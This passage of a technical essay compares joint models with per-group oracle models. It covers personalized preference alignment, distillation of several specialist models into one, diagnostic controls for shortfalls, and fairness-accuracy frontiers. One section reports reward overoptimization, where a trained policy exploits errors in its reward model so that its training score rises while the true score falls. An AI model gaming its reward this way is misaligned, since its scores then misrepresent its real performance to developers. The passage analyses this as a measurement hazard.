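| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing a layer helped small minorities in both tasks. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This fits the usual pattern, in which transfer helps most when a group has little data. The exact point at which separate models become better is uncertain, because the MaxMin scores rise and fall irregularly as the minority grows.

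The comparison is with group-specific reward models but not with group-specific policies, since both methods train one policy for the two groups. The upper reference, which scores 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics, is also a joint policy, trained by the MaxMin method on the true scores. The gap to it measures how much the minority loses through errors in the reward models, but not how much it loses by sharing a policy. The loss from sharing could be large in mathematics, where one group wants brevity and the other wants detail. Measuring it would require a policy trained for the minority alone.

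*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes how responses are scored during training. The standard method, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards. The modified method, P-GRPO, instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar preferences.

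Suppose four responses for one user have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and similar users have received 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO scores the responses −1, −1, 1 and 1, so it discourages the two weaker ones. P-GRPO scores them 2, 2, 3 and 3, so it reinforces all four, because they are better than what these users usually get. The subtraction in P-GRPO resembles excess loss, but it uses the group's past average instead of the best result the group could have.

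The main test was to predict which film a user would watch next from their profile and viewing history. An algorithm sorted the users into clusters, and all methods trained the language model Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
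| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so it depends on clusters that reflect real preferences. None of the four methods trains a separate model for each cluster, so the results show that P-GRPO improves on other joint models, but not how close it comes to the result each cluster could get from its own model. The difference in results between clusters doesn't measure this either, because some people's film choices may be harder to predict.

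### Oracles that exploit their reward model

A policy can earn a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. It describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

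*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained on medical questions, with rewards based on a list of criteria instead of a learned reward model. The training score and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training score then kept rising to 72%, while the gold score fell to about 28%.

If the developers used the final model as an oracle and recorded its training score, the reference would be 72%. A joint model with a training score of 65% and a gold score of 31% would fall 7 points short of that reference even though it serves the group better than the oracle does, so no developer should want to close this gap.

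A less flexible joint model may even have an advantage, because it has fewer ways to exploit errors in the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of possible outputs and two flawed rewards. With one, picking the highest-scoring output led to a true reward of 0.10, while a restricted method with a single bounded setting ended at 0.60. With the other, whose largest error was on an output that was already common, the restricted method ended at 0.04. A restriction therefore protects the joint model only when it prevents the model from exploiting the errors.

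The smallest groups are probably most at risk, because a reward model trained on few choices makes more errors. If the same faulty reward model both trains and scores a group's preference oracle, that oracle can become too hard to match. A hospital's oracle, by contrast, is usually too easy to match when it is trained on data from too few patients.

Developers can avoid this by asking members of the group to compare the oracle's responses with the joint model's, without knowing which is which. The comparison should include the responses with the highest rewards, because *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among those. Developers should also use such judgements to decide when to stop training the oracle, and should limit both models to the same distance from the starting model. If the group likes the joint model's responses at least as much as the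 oracle's, the joint model's lower learned reward is not evidence of a conflict.

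## Finding the cause when the joint model falls short

Even with sound labels, scores and references, a joint model may fall short of the oracles. There are four main explanations:

- **hidden group:** the model cannot see which group a case belongs to;
- **weights:** the group weights are wrong;
- **training:** something else in the training is wrong, such as its length, its starting point or the form of the objective;
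- **size:** the model is too small, so the developers are at a real frontier for models of that size.

All four can look the same to developers, who improve results for one group and find that another does worse. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes combining five expert language models into one, calls this a "see-saw effect" and attributes it to the usual ways of combining models.

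Suppose three hospitals, North, East and South, share a model whose loss has to come within 0.02 of the loss of each hospital's oracle. With equal weights, East has an excess loss of 0.10. More weight on East fixes that but raises South's excess to 0.11, and more weight on South raises North's to 0.12.

### Six controls

Each control changes one thing and keeps the rest as it was.

| Control | What changes | What stays fixed | If every group reaches its reference | If some group does not |
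|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the group | The model receives the group as an input | Data, weights, size, training | The groups needed different answers to the same input | The cause lies elsewhere, or the model has not learned to use the input |
| Sweep the weights | Each group's share of the loss | Inputs, size, length of training | The old weights neglected a group | New weights alone are not enough |
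| Train longer or from other starting points | Number of steps, initial parameters | Inputs, data, weights, size | Training had stopped early or settled on a poor solution | More of the same training is unlikely to help |
| Enlarge the joint model | Its size | Inputs, data, references | The smaller model lacked room or was harder to train | Training is at fault, if the model could hold all the oracles |
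| Shrink the oracles | Each oracle gets its share of the joint model's size | Inputs, data, references | Size is a less likely cause | Size is a more likely cause |
| Distil the oracles | The joint model learns from the oracles' predictions | Inputs, size, references | A match exists at this size, so the objective or the training was at fault | The question stays open |

A sweep over three groups in steps of 0.1, with no weight at zero, takes 36 training runs.

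For the two controls that change size, width matters more than the total number of parameters. A network three times as wide as each oracle, plus a few units to switch on the right oracle for each patient, can hold all three side by side. If a joint model of that width still falls short, a match exists but training has not found it. A network this wide has about nine times as many weights as one oracle, because every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next.

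The same reasoning applies to shrinking the oracles. If the joint model is as wide as the original oracles, three oracles a third as wide fit inside it, apart from the switching units. If these narrow oracles still reach the references, a model of about the joint model's size can match all of them. But reaching the references is hard because each narrow oracle has only a ninth of the joint model's weights. Oracles with a third of the weights are easier to train well, but they don't fit inside the joint model, so their success only suggests that size is not the problem. If they fail, the joint model may still be large enough, because it can save space by learning once what the groups have in common.

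### The three hospitals in sequence

The developers keep each change for the later steps, except the increase in model size, which they undo. The table shows each hospital's excess loss over its original oracle.

| Step | North | East | South | Explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Hidden group, weights, training, size |
| More weight on East | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 | The same four |
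| More weight on South | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | The same four |
| Reveal the hospital, equal weights | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Weights, training, size |
| Best of 36 sets of weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Training, size |
| Train three times as long, from five starting points | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Training, size |
| Make the joint model three times as wide | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Training, size |
| Shrink each oracle to a third of its weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Training; size is less likely |
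| Distil the oracles at the original size | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Training |

Revealing the hospital to the model halves East's excess, so the hidden group was one cause but not the only one. Longer training helps a little, but the training procedure could still be part of the problem because all five runs may share the same flaw.

The wider model then matches every oracle. The original model may have been too small, but a wider network can also be easier to train. The smaller oracles lose almost nothing with a third of the weights, which makes size a less likely cause. A distilled model of the original size also matches every oracle, so size was not the cause.

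The developers can now use the distilled model, even if they never find out what was wrong with the earlier training. If a rule prevents them from giving the model the hospital's name, they have to repeat the distillation without it, because this result applies only to models that receive the name.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate one or more "teachers". Here the teachers are the oracles.

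1. **Freeze the oracles.** Their parameters no longer change.
2. **Record their predictions.** Each oracle predicts the risk for its own group's training patients.
3. **Train the student.** One model, with the size and inputs of the joint model that failed, learns to give the same predictions.
4. **Score it on real outcomes.** The developers compare its loss on held-out patients with the original references, using the original tolerance.

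If q is the oracle's predicted risk for a patient and f is the student's, a common imitation loss is

q · ln(q/f) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

It is zero when the predictions agree. If the oracle predicts 30% and the student 40%, it is 0.022.

Imitation can be easier than ordinary training for two reasons. First, for a patient with a 30% risk, the record shows only a yes or a no, while the oracle gives an estimate of the risk. Second, the lowest possible imitation loss is zero for every group, so a group with unpredictable outcomes no longer dominates training that aims to improve results for the worst-served group.

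The last step matters because a student that closely imitates an oracle can also copy its mistakes. A student can also outperform its teachers, and *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) encourages this by training the student mostly on the teachers' predictions at first and mostly on the true labels towards the end.

Language models write long responses, so developers also have to decide whose responses the student learns from. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares two options. The student can learn from the teachers' recorded responses, which takes less compute but covers only situations the teachers got into. Alternatively, the student can write its own responses for the teachers to score, which also covers situations that arise from the student's mistakes.

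A failed distillation proves little about whether one model can match every oracle, because distillation is a form of training and can fail in the same ways as other training. Developers can learn more by also distilling each oracle into its own student. If a student with only one teacher falls short by as much as the joint student does, the loss comes from imitation rather than from sharing one model across groups.

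### Published cases

The idea goes back at least to 2015, when two teams each distilled single-game Atari models into one network. Both student networks matched or beat their teachers, according to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

A translation experiment comes close to the control as described. In *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Knowledge Distillation*, Tan, Ren and colleagues (2019) trained a separate model for each of 12 languages, then two joint models with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and one with distillation. They did this for translation into English and again for translation from English.

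| Direction | Joint model | Languages below their own model | Largest shortfall, BLEU points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Ordinary training | 8 of 12 | 2.24 |
| Into English | Distillation | 2 of 12 | 0.95 |
| From English | Ordinary training | 10 of 12 | 1.70 |
| From English | Distillation | 4 of 12 | 0.54 |

With a tolerance of 1 point, only the distilled models match all 12 oracles. The ordinary joint models therefore had enough capacity to match them, and fell short because of their training. The distilled models also learned from human translations, and they stopped imitating a teacher once they outscored it by a point. This makes the method a less pure test of imitation, but the result still shows that one model can match every oracle.

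Distillation can also fail at first and then succeed with the same architecture. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three 3-billion-parameter language models, one each for mathematics, programming and following instructions. They then distilled the three into one model of the same size.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Average |
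|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three teachers | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| Three students with one teacher each | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 |
| One model, reinforcement learning on all tasks | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| One model, plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| One model, rebalanced distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

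Plain distillation recovered only 35.6% of the teachers' average gain and did worse than ordinary joint training. Developers who stopped there might have concluded that one model could not hold all three skills.

Gao and colleagues first checked whether the teachers disagreed. The most confident teacher's probability was more than about 2.7 times the least confident teacher's on only 0.62% of the tokens. Leaving out the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the average score.

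The larger problem was an unintended weighting of the tasks. Instructions made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens that the student learned from, because their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for the other tasks. Giving each task an equal share of the loss raised the average by 1.17 points, almost all of it from instructions. Two further changes to the training brought the recovery to 83.4%. A sweep of a language model's weights should therefore measure each group's share of the loss, which can be very different from its share of the prompts.

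The rebalanced student still scores 1.82 points below the mathematics teacher and 1.50 below the instructions teacher. Students trained with only one teacher already fall 1.09 and 1.28 points short of those teachers, so only the remaining 0.73 and 0.22 points could come from sharing a model. With a tolerance of 1 point, the joint student therefore matches the single-teacher students but not the teachers.

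In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) distilled six specialists into one model of the same size, 35 billion parameters, which came closer to matching its teachers. Plain distillation recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average gain and left one skill 5.3 points short. The full method recovered 97.0%, and its largest shortfall was 0.8 points.

Their experiments show how much a single training choice can matter. The first stage of the method recovered 91.3% of the gain, and changing one choice at a time gave these results:

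| Change to the first stage | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the original model instead of an average of all the models' parameters | 71.4% |
| Use random training questions instead of ones that only the specialist solved | 77.4% |
| Average the loss over all tokens, so that long answers count more | 60.7% |
| Leave out an extra teacher that keeps the student near its starting point | 60.8% |

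The starting point also mattered in *No Pain, More Gain* (2026). Distillation from the shared starting model recovered a finance teacher's skill but worked less well with the tool-use and medicine teachers. Starting from merged models helped.

Liang, Qu and colleagues also found that improving one skill weakened another. After the first stage, their model scored 2.5 points below the specialist in general reasoning. When they retrained it using only that specialist as a teacher, it matched the specialist, but its domain reasoning fell from 100.2% to 96.6% of the domain specialist's score. When they used both specialists as teachers, general reasoning reached 99.6% of its specialist's score and domain reasoning reached 98.9%. Most of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the choice of teachers.

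Other gaps remain unexplained. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), a joint student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 54.0 on biology and 48.4 on tool use, while students trained only for each task scored 62.0 and 51.5. The joint model may be too small, or it may have a training fault like the ones above. A student trained on one task can also be a poor reference. In mathematics, such a student scored 10 points less than a joint student that had neither a mathematics teacher nor mathematics data, which scored 61.0.

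*Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) trained one teacher per demographic group on medical images and distilled the teachers into a single student. The paper reports higher accuracy for each group than earlier fairness methods achieved. In its classification models, the teachers and the student share a frozen network trained on all groups and differ only in the final layer. The teachers are therefore not independent oracles, and matching them would show only that the groups can share a final layer.

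### Splitting a gap between the data and the model

If every control fails, the developers still don't know how much of the gap any model could close. Two studies estimate the best achievable trade-off between a model's overall accuracy and a measure of fairness between groups. These estimates don't show whether a joint model can match each group's oracle, because a model that is equally poor for every group can count as perfectly fair.

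*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates discrimination that comes from the data, called aleatoric, from discrimination that comes from the choice of model and training, called epistemic. The paper defines a frontier as the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach while keeping unfairness below a given level, if its developers knew the data distribution exactly. The frontier reflects aleatoric discrimination, and a trained model's distance from it measures epistemic discrimination. If the frontier is at 84% for a given level of unfairness and a model at that level reaches 81%, better development could raise the model's accuracy by at most 3 points without making it less fair.

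The method searches through tables of results because nobody can search through every classifier. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a table has eight entries, which give the chance of each prediction for each group and true outcome. Many tables are impossible. If the inputs carry no information, for example, all the rows must be the same. The algorithm finds the most accurate table that is fair enough, checks whether any classifier could produce it from the inputs, adds a constraint if not, and repeats. Without these checks, the estimated accuracy limit was close to 100% at every level of fairness.

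The result is an upper limit on the best achievable accuracy, and the accuracy of any trained model is a lower limit. On US census records and on records of criminal defendants, the best existing methods came close to the upper limit, so little epistemic discrimination was left. Wang, Gao and colleagues then deleted 10% of one group's inputs and up to 70% of the other's. This lowered the frontier itself, which no better training method could have prevented. They trained and tested the models on the same records to remove sampling error, so the results don't show how close the methods would come to the limit on new people.

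Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, use oracles to estimate a frontier for one architecture. They cap each group's accuracy at that of the better of two models, one trained on that group alone and one trained on everyone. They cap overall accuracy at that of ordinary training. Within these limits, they look for the highest accuracy at each level of fairness.

Their frontier falls when both groups must receive positive predictions equally often. It is almost flat when the groups must have equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. The researchers take this as evidence that this kind of fairness need not reduce accuracy.

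That conclusion is too strong, because their limits alone can produce a flat frontier. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of the other have positive outcomes, and the highest allowed accuracies are 81% and 93%. A true positive rate of 39% and a true negative rate of 99% in both groups give exactly these accuracies, so the calculation shows perfect fairness with no loss of accuracy. Unlike the method of Wang, Gao and colleagues, it doesn't check whether a model could achieve those rates.

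Chai and colleagues trained models that give the other side of the estimate. They measured unfairness by summing the differences between the groups' two rates.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair retraining | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 65.6% | 63.9% | 38.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Census records | 85.2% | 83.5% | 20.7 points | 3.1 points |
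| Photographs of faces | 82.7% | 81.5% | 26.4 points | 3.0 points |

For these architectures, making the rates nearly equal therefore requires giving up between almost nothing and about 1.7 points of accuracy. A better training method could lower the upper bound, and checking which rates are achievable could raise the lower bound.
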